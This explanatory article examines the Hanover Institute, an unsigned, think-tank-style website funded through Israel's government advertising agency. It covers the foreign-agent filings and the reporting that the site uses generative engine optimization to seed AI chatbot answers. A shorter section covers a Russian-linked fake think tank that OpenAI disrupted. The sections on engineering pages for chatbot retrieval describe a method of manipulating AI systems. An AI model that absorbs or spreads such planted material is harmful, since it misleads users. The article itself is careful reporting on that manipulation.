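# The Hanover Institute: unsigned reports, think-tank presentation and Israeli government funding

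## What was published and who reported it

The Hanover Institute for Public Policy is the name on a website that in August 2026 began publishing large numbers of research-style reports on Israel, Palestinians and antisemitism. None of them names an author. Piro, a New York media company, distributes the reports for LaPam, Israel's government advertising agency, under a contract with Havas Media Germany, the Frankfurt company of a French advertising group. The site looks like that of a think tank, but reporters found no legal entity behind the name. Journalists in the United States, Britain and Israel wrote about the site in the second half of August, and most of them concluded that its intended readers include AI chatbots.

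### The reports

Between 6 and 14 August 2026, the site published 124 reports totaling more than 560,000 words, close to the length of *War and Peace*. The reports averaged about 4,500 words each. Seventy-three of them, totaling almost 354,000 words, appeared on 12 and 13 August. These figures come from a Guardian count that Wullman (2026) reported in *124 reports in nine days* for the Israeli news site Ynet.

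Almost every headline is a question that a person might type into a chatbot, such as "Is Anti-Zionism Antisemitism?", "Did Israel Expel Palestinians From Their Land?" or "Is Israel Carrying Out a Genocide in Gaza?" The reports are neutral in tone and cite many references, but according to Wullman, the Guardian found that they consistently frame the evidence in ways that weaken criticism of Israel. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) mentions one exception, a report that calls foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, although Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu has promoted that explanation.

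One of the reports in the US Justice Department's files, the Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do the Rothschilds Control the World’s Banks?* (2026), compares how ChatGPT and the search function of the discussion site Reddit handle 20 questions about the Rothschild banking family. It reports that ChatGPT rejected the conspiracy theory all 20 times, while 56% of 135 relevant Reddit posts affirmed it and 8% corrected it. The page also has charts, a section on method and limitations, frequently asked questions and a bibliography that labels most items as peer-reviewed, preprint or something else. A note at the foot describes the institute's work as data-driven research and says its reports take "no policy positions".

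Responsible Statecraft described all the reports as about Israel and Palestine, but the Rothschild report is about a conspiracy theory and the platforms that carry it, and Hanover Institute for Public Policy's *Do Large Language Models Have Racial Bias?* (2026) is about chatbots' treatment of racial, ethnic and religious groups.

Those two reports also make it less clear when publication began. The page on racial bias is dated 25 June 2026 and the Rothschild page 7 July, and both are marked "updated August 6". *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026), published by NoonPost, an outlet openly hostile to Israel, took a similar June date as a sign that the site existed before the August wave. Porath (2026) wrote in *Israel's flailing chatbot army*, published in +972 Magazine, that the site appears to have gone live in early August. The page dates cannot settle the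 matter because the publisher sets them. The Guardian's count also starts on 6 August, so the 124 may include some older texts that the publisher reissued that day.

### Foreign-agent filings and writing for chatbots

The public record on the site exists largely because of the Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA). This US law requires people and companies that do political or publicity work for foreign governments, companies or individuals to register with the Justice Department and disclose the arrangement. These registrants must submit a separate copy of the U.S. Department of Justice's *Exhibit A to Registration Statement* for each foreign principal, the party they act for. They must also label and file copies of the material they distribute for a principal, which the law calls "informational materials".

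In its filing of 2 June 2026, Piro (2026) named itself as registrant and Havas Media Germany, on behalf of LaPam, as foreign principal. The U.S. Department of Justice received copies of the two reports above on 7 August. Piro submitted further informational materials on 31 August, 2 September and 4 September, well after the Guardian's count ended (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026). The figure of 124 covers only nine days of output, so the total is probably higher.

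Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing and arranging web pages so that AI chatbots are more likely to find, use and cite them. It grew out of search engine optimization, which aims to rank pages high in search results. A chatbot with web access turns the user's question into search queries, reads some of the results and writes an answer from them. A page has a better chance of being used if its headline matches the question and its findings appear in short passages that make sense on their own. NoonPost cites a research paper, first released in 2023, that tested about 10,000 queries and found that adding citations, statistics and quotations raised a source's visibility by up to about 40% in some systems. A page can be used this way without being in the model's training data. Training is a separate, slower route into a chatbot's answers and is much harder to observe from outside.

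The evidence that the Hanover reports are an exercise in GEO is circumstantial but fairly strong. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* points to the site's llms.txt file, which is meant to make a website easier for language models to read. Piro sells a service named "AI Story Optimization". One reason the Rothschild report gives for studying Reddit is that AI assistants increasingly cite it. Piro's filings, however, do not mention influencing language models as an aim, a caveat that Politis' *Politico Probe Examines Israeli Effort to Shape AI Responses on Gaza* repeats from Politico's original story.

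### The order of the reporting

Jacob Wendler was the first to report on the site, in Politico's influence newsletter on 14 August 2026, under the headline "Israeli PR wants to answer your ChatGPT questions". Responsible Statecraft, a US foreign-policy magazine, followed on 17 August. Novara Media, a left-wing British outlet, published *Israel Is Trying to Game ChatGPT Results About Gaza and the IDF* (2026) on 21 August, and the technology site 404 Media covered the story on 25 August. The Guardian published its investigation on 26 August, the same day as Gizmodo's *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*.

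Ynet published two versions by Israel Wullman on 27 August. The Hebrew one, *מכון פיקטיבי ומאות מאמרים* (2026) ("A fictitious institute and hundreds of articles"), came out three and a half hours before the English one. Its headline describes the effort to influence ChatGPT as a failure, while the English headline describes it as still in progress.

| Outlet | Date | What it found itself | What it took from others |
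|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 14 August | Link between the site and Piro's filings; technical traces of Res, a company that sells GEO services; chatbots citing the reports; a statement from Piro | |
| Responsible Statecraft | 17 August | At least 100 reports; an AI-text detector's verdict on 12 of them; an outside analyst's comment | The filing and Piro's statement, from Politico |
| Novara Media | 21 August | Chatbot tests that produced no Hanover citations | Nearly everything else, from Politico; one chatbot test, from the Jerusalem Post |
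| 404 Media | 25 August | A detector's verdict on three reports; the llms.txt file; its own reading of the filings and invoices | Discovery of the site, from Politico |
| The Guardian | 26 August | Counts of reports, words and recurring phrases; no sign of a legal entity | |
| Gizmodo | 26 August | A reading of the About page; an email without an answer | Counts and missing entity, from the Guardian; technical points, from 404 Media |
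| Ynet | 27 August | Nothing of its own on how the institute is set up | The Guardian; in Hebrew also Politico and 404 Media |

The coverage relies on few original sources. The exact figures of 124 reports and 560,000 words come only from the Guardian, though other articles repeat them, and Porath was still doing so on 6 October. The general scale is better supported, because Responsible Statecraft had counted at least 100 reports nine days before the Guardian published. The finding that no legal entity exists also comes from the Guardian's search, which Gizmodo and Ynet report without adding one of their own. Responsible Statecraft and 404 Media tested separately for AI authorship, using different software and different samples.

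Independent tests of chatbots produced different results. Politico asked ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search service, neutral questions about Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism, and both cited Hanover reports. A week later, Novara Media put similar questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity and got no Hanover citations. In a test that Novara Media mentions, The Jerusalem Post found that Perplexity relied heavily on the Hanover site when asked whether the Israeli army is the world's most moral. These results can all be true, since a chatbot's sources vary with the wording of the question and the day. They establish that the reports reached some answers, but do not establish how often. According to Politis, Politico cautioned that a citation does not prove that a model trained on the material or that its answers in general have shifted.

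The coverage looks broader than it is partly because some of it was copied. Common Dreams, a progressive US news site, ran the Responsible Statecraft article almost word for word. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1659* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists only two reports, from Politico and the Guardian. The list fairly reflects where most of the later coverage comes from, though it leaves out the detector tests.

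Repetition also introduced errors. Novara Media credited the successful chatbot tests to Piro, which would be a remarkable admission by the company. This is almost certainly a mistake, since every other account credits them to Politico. Politis reported that Politico had technical evidence suggesting that Res helped to create or host the website. Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026) states as fact that Res built and operated it.

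News outlets made the most mistakes about the registration. 404 Media wrote that Hanover is registered as a foreign agent, Gizmodo wrote that Havas has to file the paperwork, and Ynet's English article said that Piro registered the site in August. All three accounts conflict with Piro's own form. Piro is the registrant and filed the form on 2 June. In August it submitted copies of the reports.

### Gizmodo's article

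Matt Novak's short article for Gizmodo mostly summarizes others' findings. He cites Politico's estimate that Israel has spent at least $100 million since 2023 on influencing opinion in the United States, and says that some of Israel's wider spending goes on placing material where chatbots will pick it up. He describes GEO as related to search engine optimization and notes that Israel is far from its only user. To explain Israel's motive, he cites opinion polls. In Pew Research's latest figures, 60% of American adults, and 70% of those under 50, hold a negative view of Israel, and half of Americans now use AI chatbots.

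Novak relays the Guardian's findings about the institute's missing legal entity and address, quotes the site's defence of leaving its researchers unnamed, and reports 404 Media's view that AI wrote most of the content. Novak took more care than most outlets relaying the story by noting that Gizmodo could not independently confirm 404 Media's view.

The filings do not support the division of labour in Novak's article, which has Havas creating the content and Piro "seeding the site" with it. Novak also writes that the reports try to suggest that anti-Zionism is the same as antisemitism. That may be a reasonable reading of the reports on the subject, but not everything on the site fits it. The Rothschild report's method section says that criticism of Israel or Zionism as politics "is not antisemitism", and the report excluded such criticism from the posts it counted as affirming the conspiracy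 theory.

Gizmodo's headline calls the institute an "opaque group", but Novak also observes that the site does not hide its affiliations on its About page, while leaving plenty of questions unanswered. The two descriptions are compatible because the page lists the client but not who wrote the reports or what sort of body the institute is.

Novak emailed questions to the group on Wednesday 26 August, got no immediate answer, and promised to update the article if one came. The article carries no such update. 404 Media had asked Piro and the institute for comment and heard from neither, and Politico had heard nothing from the institute, Havas, LaPam or the Israeli embassy. The one known reply to a reporter came from Daniel Rosenberg, Piro's co-founder, who told Politico that the firm's job was to "put accurate, sourced facts into the public record" and to counter misinformation about Israel.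 Calcalist words the quote differently, giving the task as to "integrate accurate and authoritative facts into the public discourse", which reads like a translation into Hebrew and back. The same Calcalist article lists Piro among those who did not respond.

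## Whether the institute exists, and what makes it look like a think tank

The AI Incident Database's extract of the Guardian article opens with a website bearing the name of a think tank "that does not exist". Whether that is right depends on what "exist" means. The name is in use, since anyone can read the site. But an institute would normally also be a legally recognized organization with premises and staff, and the evidence differs on each of these points.

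### Looking for a legal entity

Daniel Rosenberg signed Piro's Justice Department filings under penalty of perjury, which makes them better evidence than anything on the website. Piro, Inc.'s *Registration Statement* (2026), dated 2 June, lists Piro as the only registrant and does not mention Hanover. Registrants must name any other people or organizations that will help prepare or distribute the material, and Piro named only Havas Media Germany. Under website addresses, it wrote "to be determined". The work order filed with the contract is for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot". It covers audience research, scriptwriting and video production, and does not mention an institute, a think tank or researchers. 404 Media also found a second Havas document, filed on 20 June, for another $100,000 and two months of work. That may be the order for the reports, since Novara Media describes them as a $100,000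 campaign.

If Piro had already expected a separate body to write the reports, it should have listed that body. But the form reflects the plan on 2 June, and the earliest known date on a Hanover page is 25 June, so the name may have come later. In the U.S. Department of Justice list of filings, the entries from 7 August to 4 September are all under Piro's name and registration number, and Hanover is not listed as a registrant or a foreign principal. The evidence fits either a name that Piro or one of its clients made up for the site or a small company that somebody set up in June and left out of the paperwork.

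Press accounts go further than the filings, to varying degrees. Wullman, in Ynet's English edition, writes that the institute has "no apparent legal existence" and, citing the Guardian, that it apparently is not a legal entity in any jurisdiction. Gizmodo made the same claim without "apparently". Porath, writing in October, was more careful and reported "no stated legal entity behind it", which readers can check on the site. AIthropology Lab's *לייצר את המקור כדי לייצר את התשובה* (2026) ("Producing the source in order to produce the answer"), a Hebrew commentary on the case, similarly reports no identified legal entity and no staff or address that the public can identify. Ynet's Hebrew edition was the bluntest, with "a fictitious institute" in its headline.

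According to Wullman, the site's terms of use apply the laws of "the state in which the Institute is established" without identifying the state. A governing-law clause normally names one so that users and courts know which law applies to a dispute. This clause helps only someone who already knows where the institute is established. The wording implies that the institute was established somewhere. That may be true, or the wording may come from an unfinished template. If there is no entity, the clause does not identify any law, and a court would have to work out from other facts whose website it was.

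The site would not be unlawful merely because the Hanover Institute was not a legal entity. "Think tank" is not a legal category in the United States, and nobody needs a corporation or a licence to publish reports. A company can publish under almost any name. Most states require a business that trades under another name to register it, often as a "doing business as" name, but registration does not create a second organization, and the company remains liable for what it does under that name. People can also work together under a name as an unincorporated association, in most cases without filing anything, or run a named project inside an existing charity. FARA can apply to any of these arrangements because the duty to register falls on the agent, whatever the agent calls its publications.

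Established research groups also operate under names that have no separate legal existence, and that alone does not make them fake. MacroPolo, a research site on China's economy, is one example. Unlike the Hanover Institute, it names the organization that readers can write to or sue in the first sentence of its *Terms of Use*, which identifies the provider as "The Henry M. Paulson, Jr. Institute d/b/a Macropolo".

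Failing to find a record is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the United States has no national company register. Each state keeps its own, county clerks hold some registrations of trading names, and an organization's legal name can differ from the one on its website. An unincorporated association may not appear in any of these records. A newspaper could not realistically check every register covered by the phrase "in any jurisdiction", and Gizmodo repeats the Guardian's result without explaining how the Guardian reached it.

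NYS Department of State's *Entity Information* (2016), a printout that Piro filed with its registration, lists that company's identification number, date of formation, county, status, chief executive and address for legal papers. A similar page for Hanover would settle whether it exists as a legal entity. It might not show who owns or runs it, because New York's database does not name the shareholders or directors of ordinary corporations, and the only officer it lists is the chief executive. The information on Piro was current to September 2016, and the address differs from the one the company gave the Justice Department ten years later.

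A search can also turn up the wrong organization. SourceWatch's *Talk:Hanover Institute* (2009), a discussion page on a wiki about lobbying and public relations, concerns an older non-profit with nearly the same name. Its editors discussed the non-profit's lack of board meetings and a 2006 "certificate of revival", which restores a lapsed corporation. Nothing known connects that organization with the 2026 website, but someone searching hastily could find its record and conclude that the institute is real and at least twenty years old.

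The institute still looks unlikely to be a separate legal entity. The registration form, the terms of use and the site's footer were all natural places to name one, but none of them does. A certificate from a single state could overturn this conclusion.

### Premises, staff and a name

Wullman reports that the site gives no physical address. The Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, publishes two, in California and Washington, with opening hours. This difference is weak evidence about whether Hanover exists, since small research groups often work without an office and anyone can put a street address on a web page. Hanover's web address is also slightly uncertain, because Novara Media linked to a site ending in .com and Porath linked to one of the same name ending in .org. Either the publisher uses both or one of the links is wrong.

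The Hanover Institute's site lists no employees, and its reports have no bylines. Somebody planned the site and put the reports online, but nobody has found a sign that those people work for an institute. Piro's registration lists three people who serve the LaPam account and describes the work of all three as strategic communications and media relations. None of them has a Hanover title.

Hanover does exist as a publishing name. The filed reports carry a logo and a 2026 copyright line in the name of The Hanover Institute for Public Policy. The copyright line does not prove incorporation, because US law allows owners to identify themselves in a notice by a generally known alternative name. The reports present the institute as an organization with a research programme. Its report on chatbots and racial bias, for instance, describes the portrayal of a group as one influence on how people see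 that group, "which is why the Institute measures it". The institute's *Does Antisemitism Rise After Conflict?* (2026) has the same phrase in its conclusion. In both reports the measurements come from other people's studies.

### "Fake", "purported", "opaque" and "synthetic"

Reporters agreed on most of the facts but described them differently. Responsible Statecraft called Hanover a "fake think tank" and "not a real think tank", on the grounds that its reports have no bylines and that Piro created it for LaPam. Those grounds only weakly support the label, since publications omit bylines for various reasons and a government can found a genuine research institute. The magazine also overstated the site's disclaimer, reporting that the organization "was created" on LaPam's behalf. The footer in the filed copies names Piro as the distributor of the material but does not identify who created the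 institute.

A better argument for calling the institute "fake" is that its site has the outward parts of a research organization, including a founder and a page of standards, but nobody has been able to find the organization. In that sense the word is probably fair, though it would be unfair if readers took it to mean that the site conceals whose work it is, because the footer names the Israeli agency. Calling the institute fake also doesn't establish whether its reports are accurate.

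The word "fictitious" in Ynet's Hebrew headline means much the same as "fake", but it also has a technical meaning in American company law. According to the New York State Department of State's printout, a "fictitious name" is the name an out-of-state company must use in New York if its real name is unavailable there.

"Purported" is the safest label because it commits a writer only to saying that the site presents itself as an institute, but it doesn't tell readers what reporters found when they looked into it. Wullman uses the word in his first sentence, and the AI Incident Database uses it in the title of its entry. Both also depart from it. Wullman's headline uses "fake", while the database lists the institute with Piro and the Israeli government among the entities that allegedly deployed the AI systems in the incident, as if it were an ordinary organization.

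Gizmodo calls the institute "opaque", which is accurate in that the institute doesn't give an address, staff or state of establishment. But the word also suggests an organization with hidden inner workings, and there may be no organization at all. Later in the same article, Gizmodo calls it a "ghost think tank", which suggests roughly the opposite, that no real organization exists.

404 Media uses "synthetic" to make two separate claims, that somebody manufactured the institute for a client and that AI wrote its reports. The filings make the first likely, since Piro signed its contract in April and had no website to declare in June. The second appears in the line beneath the headline, which mentions "AI written essays", and rests on AI-text detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. It has no bearing on whether the institute exists, because either a real or an invented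 institute could publish reports written by AI or by people.

Novara Media described the institute as "a new think tank" with ties to the Israeli government's favoured PR firm. This description has the least support of all of these because it relies on the site's account of itself. A phrase such as "a government-funded publication presented as a think tank" would be clumsier, but evidence supports every part of it.

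### How the site resembles a think tank

Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, told Responsible Statecraft that the site was a "perfect mimicry of a typical credible American think tank". Lee pointed to the generic name, the layout and the red, white and blue colour scheme, and thought the publisher was targeting Americans who use search engines or chatbots to learn about the conflict. Lee credited the articles with the concrete statistics and strong citations that language models favour, and did not tell the magazine that the articles were false.

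The name combines a place with a field of study. Many real think tanks have names of this kind, such as the Manhattan Institute, a conservative group in New York. In the filed copy of the racial-bias page, the menu has entries for research, methodology and an About page. The footer adds "Mission & Standards", a newsletter, seven topics and seven formats, including "Data Report", "Explainer", "Narrative Analysis" and "Trend Analysis". Large institutes sort their output this way because different teams produce different kinds of work. On a site that was a few weeks old, the same categories suggest departments that nobody has shown to exist.

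The site imitates a think tank imperfectly. Its menus have no entry for experts, a board, events or jobs, and experts are the main feature of most think-tank sites.

The reports closely follow the conventions of applied research. *Does Antisemitism Rise After Conflict?* has much the same layout as the Rothschild report, and it repeatedly warns that the studies it cites found correlations in time and did not establish that conflict causes antisemitism. It also distinguishes the share of antisemitic comments in a sample from the number of incidents counted by a monitoring group. Responsible Statecraft mentions footnotes, but the filed copies put the author and year in brackets in the text, usually with a note on whether the work is peer-reviewed. The website invites readers to judge it by its sources, but 404 Media found that its articles cite real sources without linking to them.

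Some reports present original research. Hanover Institute's *We Measured the Same Antisemitic Conspiracy in Search and in the Feed* (2026) is labeled a "First-Party Study", and the Hanover Institute for Public Policy report on the Rothschilds has "We asked ChatGPT and Reddit" in its title. Responsible Statecraft describes another report, which found contested claims in 19 of the 36 most-watched explainer videos on Israel and Gaza, most of them in line with the Palestinian narrative. Someone has to decide which claims count as contested in such a study. Readers would know who had decided if the study came from a university or an established institute, but they cannot identify the people behind "we" in these reports.

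The site also gains some authority by mentioning peer review, in which independent experts check research before publication. Responsible Statecraft quotes the site's claim that "cited research is peer-reviewed and academic" and points out that the reports often cite the Israeli army and foreign ministry. The racial-bias report also contradicts the claim, since it labels four of its five sources as preprints, which are papers that have not been peer-reviewed. Even if the claim were true, it would apply only to the research cited, not to the institute's own reports. Fraser Institute's *Peer Review* describes how a think tank can have its own work checked. The Canadian institute sends new research to at least one internal and two external experts, and where possible the external reviewers do not know whose work they are reading. Neither the racial-bias report nor the one on antisemitism after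 conflict mentions any reviewer.

According to its mission statement, Hanover "studies the inputs fueling antisemitism in the United States", and its reports "take no policy positions". Respectable think tanks make similar disclaimers, though this one sounds odd from an institute "for Public Policy". Manhattan Institute's *Research Integrity* and Hudson Institute's *Institutional Integrity and Transparency* both state that the institution takes no positions on policy. They mean that their scholars may argue for whatever they like under their own names, and that nobody should attribute those arguments to the institution. Hanover has no named scholars, so its disclaimer has to cover the reports themselves.

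The reports on racial bias and on antisemitism after conflict fit the claim of "no policy positions" in a narrow sense, because neither recommends a law or a government action. But when Piro's Justice Department form asked whether its work for LaPam would include political activities, Piro answered "yes", adding that these "may include communications activities intended to influence the U.S. public". FARA's definition of political activity covers attempts to sway the public on US policy or on the political interests of a foreign government. A report can serve that purpose without making recommendations, through the questions it takes up and the weight it gives to each side's evidence. Readers who take "no policy positions" as a promise of disinterested research would be misled.

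The only personal element on the site is a story about its unnamed "original founder", which 404 Media quotes in full. In the story, the founder, aged ten, asks his grandmother's husband about the numbers on his arm and learns that he survived Auschwitz. As an adult, the founder comes to understand how recent that hatred was and how close it had come to his own family. The passage ends with the statement that the story explains the work and is not "a credential for it".

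Nobody has identified the founder, so nobody can confirm or refute the story. It may well be true of someone involved, but it is very weak evidence that an institute exists, and two details fit poorly with the rest of the record. "Original founder" implies a history, perhaps with later leaders, but the site's earliest known page dates from June 2026. The story also attributes the work to a private moral commitment, while according to the filings it originated in a contract with an advertising group. Both could be true, since someone with that family history could have pitched the project or taken the job. But the passage encourages readers to trust a particular person, while elsewhere on the site they are asked to disregard who is behind the research.

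### What established think tanks share with Hanover, and what they have besides

Foreign government money does not by itself separate Hanover from a real think tank. Hudson, a conservative institute in Washington, refuses contributions from non-democratic foreign governments and anyone acting for them, but its policy does not rule out money from democratic ones. Disclosure rules are loose enough that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate bill *S. 4987* (2022) to make certain non-profits report their foreign funding to the Attorney General. Piro's registration already puts Hanover's backing on file with the Attorney General's department. The Manhattan Institute keeps its donors' names private, though it directs readers to its tax return. The public can find out more about who funds Hanover than about who funds some institutes whose standing nobody disputes.

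Hanover's statement on its independence is also conventional. According to AIthropology Lab, Hanover says on its site that its funder does not choose topics, review drafts or approve conclusions before publication. Hudson accepts contributions on the understanding that they do not buy a particular outcome, and the Manhattan Institute says its scholars' "conclusions are their own". All such statements are self-serving, and a policy on a website does not prove that anyone follows it.

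Guarantees of independence have some value at other think tanks because they concern identifiable people. The Brookings Institution gives its scholars final authority over their methods, analysis and conclusions. Its president, Cecilia Rouse, reports to a board of trustees with legal duties to the institution. If a donor pressured a Brookings scholar, the scholar could object publicly or resign, and outsiders could compare the scholar's work before and after the donation. Scholars at the Manhattan Institute draw up their research plans with its president and senior staff, and the institute does no research under contract. Hanover has no known researcher whose independence could be protected, so its guarantee rests on the word of an unknown publisher.

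Responsible Statecraft found reports that depart from the Israeli government's line, such as the one on foreign funding of universities. These reports are some evidence that LaPam does not dictate every conclusion. They are weaker evidence of an independent institute, because a publicity firm that wanted chatbots to treat its material as credible would also have reason to include a few such reports.

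### The International Burke Institute

Another doubtful think tank, the International Burke Institute, came to light in the same week as most of the Hanover coverage. On 25 August, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) that it had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Russia and whose users had been promoting the Burke Institute. The institute described itself as an "expert community" and had a street address in Israel and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. The account users connected through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian.

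Burke's website claimed many experts, including Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, found that the list included at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, Brandt's own think tank, and that none of them had heard of Burke. The website also claimed UNICEF as a partner, which UNICEF denied. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, reported for Fortune that the list included scholars who had died before Burke was founded. Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whose article appeared on the site, told Fortune that she had no association with it.

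OpenAI checked 36 articles that Burke's site linked to its experts and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. In some cases Burke had also changed the author. For example, it credited an Australian professor of food science with a paper on migration governance that three researchers had written for the Migration Policy Institute. Fortune reported that all 34 articles had the wrong names, which goes beyond OpenAI's finding. After OpenAI published, Burke replaced the food scientist's name with a real author's and issued a statement maintaining that it was a legitimate think tank. Brandt noticed that no person had signed the statement and that Burke lists no founder or leader.

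No one has found that Hanover did any of this. It attributes nothing to scholars who did not write it, and every filed page with the full footer names LaPam. However, Porath reports that the site originally claimed to have no external funding. If that is right, the two cases differed less before the disclosure appeared. The disclosure was in place by 7 August, when the Justice Department received its first copies.

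Burke had an address and a list of experts, so adding them would not make Hanover more trustworthy unless someone could verify them. Burke's false claims were at least specific enough for investigators to check. Fortune could telephone Aaronson, and Brandt could ask colleagues. Hanover's claims about itself mention a founder, researchers and a state without naming any of them, so investigators have nobody to contact.

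The evidence that Burke exists may even be stronger than the evidence that the Hanover Institute does. OpenAI found online traces suggesting that a handful of real people in Israel had represented Burke at conferences and in article submissions, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia. No one is known to have appeared anywhere on behalf of the Hanover Institute.

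## Who pays for it and who is known to work on it

The people and companies on the public record are connected to the Hanover website only indirectly, and most of what is known about them comes from Piro's filings with the US Justice Department. The filings show clearly that the Israeli government is the customer, but they are much less clear about how much of its money went into the website, and they do not identify anyone as an author.

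### The chain of contracts

On 30 April 2026, Havas Media Germany issued Piro a work order for communications work on behalf of LaPam. Piro registered as a foreign agent on 2 June. On the U.S. Department of Justice form for foreign principals, it classed its client as a foreign government and named LaPam as the agency it represented. Piro therefore did not have to answer the form's questions about who owns, directs and finances a corporate client. As a result, the forms contain nothing about the agreement between LaPam and Havas, including its value and the share Havas keeps.

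Piro registered 33 days after the date on the contract. An agent has ten days to register and may not start work before doing so, so Piro appears to have been late. But the work order made all its dates "subject to contract execution and client approval", so the engagement may have begun after 30 April. Piro also declared on 2 June that it had not yet done any work for the client that would require registration.

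LaPam is probably more a channel for the money than its source. When Havas's American arm registered in December 2018, it listed its client as Israel's tourism ministry "through" LaPam (Havas Media Group USA, 2018). The Jerusalem Post (2026), in the fullest account of Piro's later filings, reports that one of Piro's two work orders was for an initiative of Israel's Foreign Ministry.

One of Piro's contacts also seems to come from that ministry. The form asks for the name and title of each official the registrant deals with, but Piro entered only the names "Eran Shayovitch; Guy Getz". Stateline Press, a small blog that draws on an October 2025 article in Responsible Statecraft, describes an Eran Shayovich, without the "t", as chief of staff at the Foreign Ministry. It says he was also the main contact on another Israeli contract in the United States and led "Project 545", a programme to strengthen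 Israel's public diplomacy. The two spellings almost certainly refer to the same man. Getz's position is unknown.

When work passes through a long chain of contractors, even business partners may not know whom they are dealing with. In July 2026, Responsible Statecraft asked the Daily Caller, a conservative news site, about ad space it had sold to representatives of another Havas subcontractor. A spokesperson said the site had not known it was doing business with the Israeli government, although LaPam appeared as the buyer.

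The link between Piro and the website is the least documented part of the chain. On 7 August Piro began filing Hanover reports as informational materials under the same registration, which shows that it distributes them for LaPam. Responsible Statecraft, Novara Media and Calcalist all write that Piro created the institute. This is probably true, but neither the June forms nor the website's footer confirms it.

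Other companies may have worked on the site. Gizmodo gives Havas a role in the content, which may be partly right, because Piro's registration names Havas as a participant. The role of Res, which sells GEO services, is more doubtful. Porath writes that Piro's filings revealed that the website was built with Res's service, but the June forms do not mention Res. If Res helped to prepare or distribute the reports, Piro should have added it to the registration.

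### Owners, staff and subcontractors

Piro, Inc. is a private New York corporation. A New York State Department of State printout dates its first filing to 19 July 2010 and lists Daniel Rosenberg as chief executive. In its registration, Piro described its business as "Media Company" and reported that Rosenberg and Timothy Piper each own 50% of the shares. The two founders are co-presidents, and the company has no outside investors. On this account, neither Havas nor the Israeli government owns any part of Piro, and their connection to it is purely contractual.

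Responsible Statecraft describes Rosenberg as the producer of Spike Lee's *Inside Man*. His film background suits a contract for scripts and video better than one for public policy research. Piper, who lives in Australia, filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Short Form Registration Statement* (2026), which individuals complete if they do more than clerical work for a foreign principal. He described his work for LaPam as part-time and his pay as a salary that does not depend solely on this client.

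The third person in Piro's registration, Carlos Cruz, has no job title on the form. The form lists "strategic communications and media relations services" for him and the two founders, which could cover writing reports, pitching stories to journalists or managing the account.

Two more people registered over the summer. According to The Jerusalem Post, Hai Tran registered on 22 July as a subcontractor to Piro, with the title "Digital Strategist" and a flat fee of $50,000. Ashira Solomon's short form appears in the U.S. Department of Justice list of filings under 19 August, after the busiest days of publication. The list does not give her role.

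There may be others, because the department seems to number each type of document in order, and Solomon's short form is number 7. Rosenberg, Piper, Cruz and Tran would account for four of the six before it. The other two could be corrected versions of the same forms, or forms for people no reporter has mentioned.

None of these people is known to have written a Hanover report. The Jerusalem Post notes that the filings do not establish that Tran worked on Hanover at all. A digital strategist who joined two weeks before the August wave could plausibly have helped launch the site, but could equally well have worked on a campaign of short videos.

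### The April order

The work order of 30 April is for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot" worth $900,000. It has six priced items.

| Item | Main services | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy and content development | Audience research, messaging, scripts, management of content review and approval | $190,000 |
| Production oversight and creative direction | Supervision of video production, editorial supervision, quality control | $80,000 |
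| Production costs | Directors, crews, on-camera talent, locations, equipment, editing, music | $400,000 |
| Distribution advice and evaluation | Launch advice, performance monitoring, final evaluation | $95,000 |
| Strategy and media consultation | Choice of platforms, coordination with media buyers | $35,000 |
| Measurement and analytics | Fees for an outside measurement company, tracking, reports | $100,000 |
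| **Total** | | **$900,000** |

More than half of this money, $480,000, is for making or supervising video, and part of the first item pays for scripts. A website of long written reports does not need actors, locations or licensed music. In the registration, Piro also listed short-form video platforms among its means of distribution.

Some of the order's wording could cover written work. "Content architecture" could describe a website's structure, and "editorial supervision across all content variants" could extend to articles. Audience research might also have served both projects, so some of the $900,000 could have reached the institute. Read on its own, though, the order appears to be for a series of videos. Responsible Statecraft read it in much the same way in July, before anyone had reported on Hanover, describing a $900,000 contract with Rosenberg "to produce pro-Israel media content".

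### The July order

The $100,000 work order is a better fit for the institute. The Jerusalem Post reports that Piro amended its registration on 29 July to add the order, which was dated 20 July and was for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative". Piro was to provide strategy, research, editorial development, production and distribution planning for a Foreign Ministry public information project. The order called for "accurate, substantiated, and accessible content" about Israel and other subjects that the client and the ministry would identify. This is hard to reconcile with the website's claim that its funder does not choose topics. Havas was to pay in two monthly installments of $50,000.

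404 Media dates the same sum to 20 June, but July is much more likely. Everything-PR (2026), a public relations trade site, also reports that Piro filed an updated agreement on 29 July and that the contract dates from that month. Tran's registration on 22 July fits a July date too, if Piro needed him because of the new order. The date matters because a July order would have left Piro about two and a half weeks to prepare the August reports, rather than six or seven.

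Piro also changed its description of its work over the summer. In June it told the Justice Department only that it might try to influence the American public. In later paperwork quoted by 404 Media, it described "factual, source-supported informational materials" meant to "educate" that public through "publicly distributed content". This wording closely describes the Hanover reports. Novara Media and Calcalist both link it to the $100,000 and treat that sum as the budget for the articles.

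The timing also suggests a link between Havas's order and the reports. Havas ordered factual written content on 20 July, and Piro reported the order on 29 July. The first large batch of reports appeared on 6 August, and Piro began filing copies the next day.

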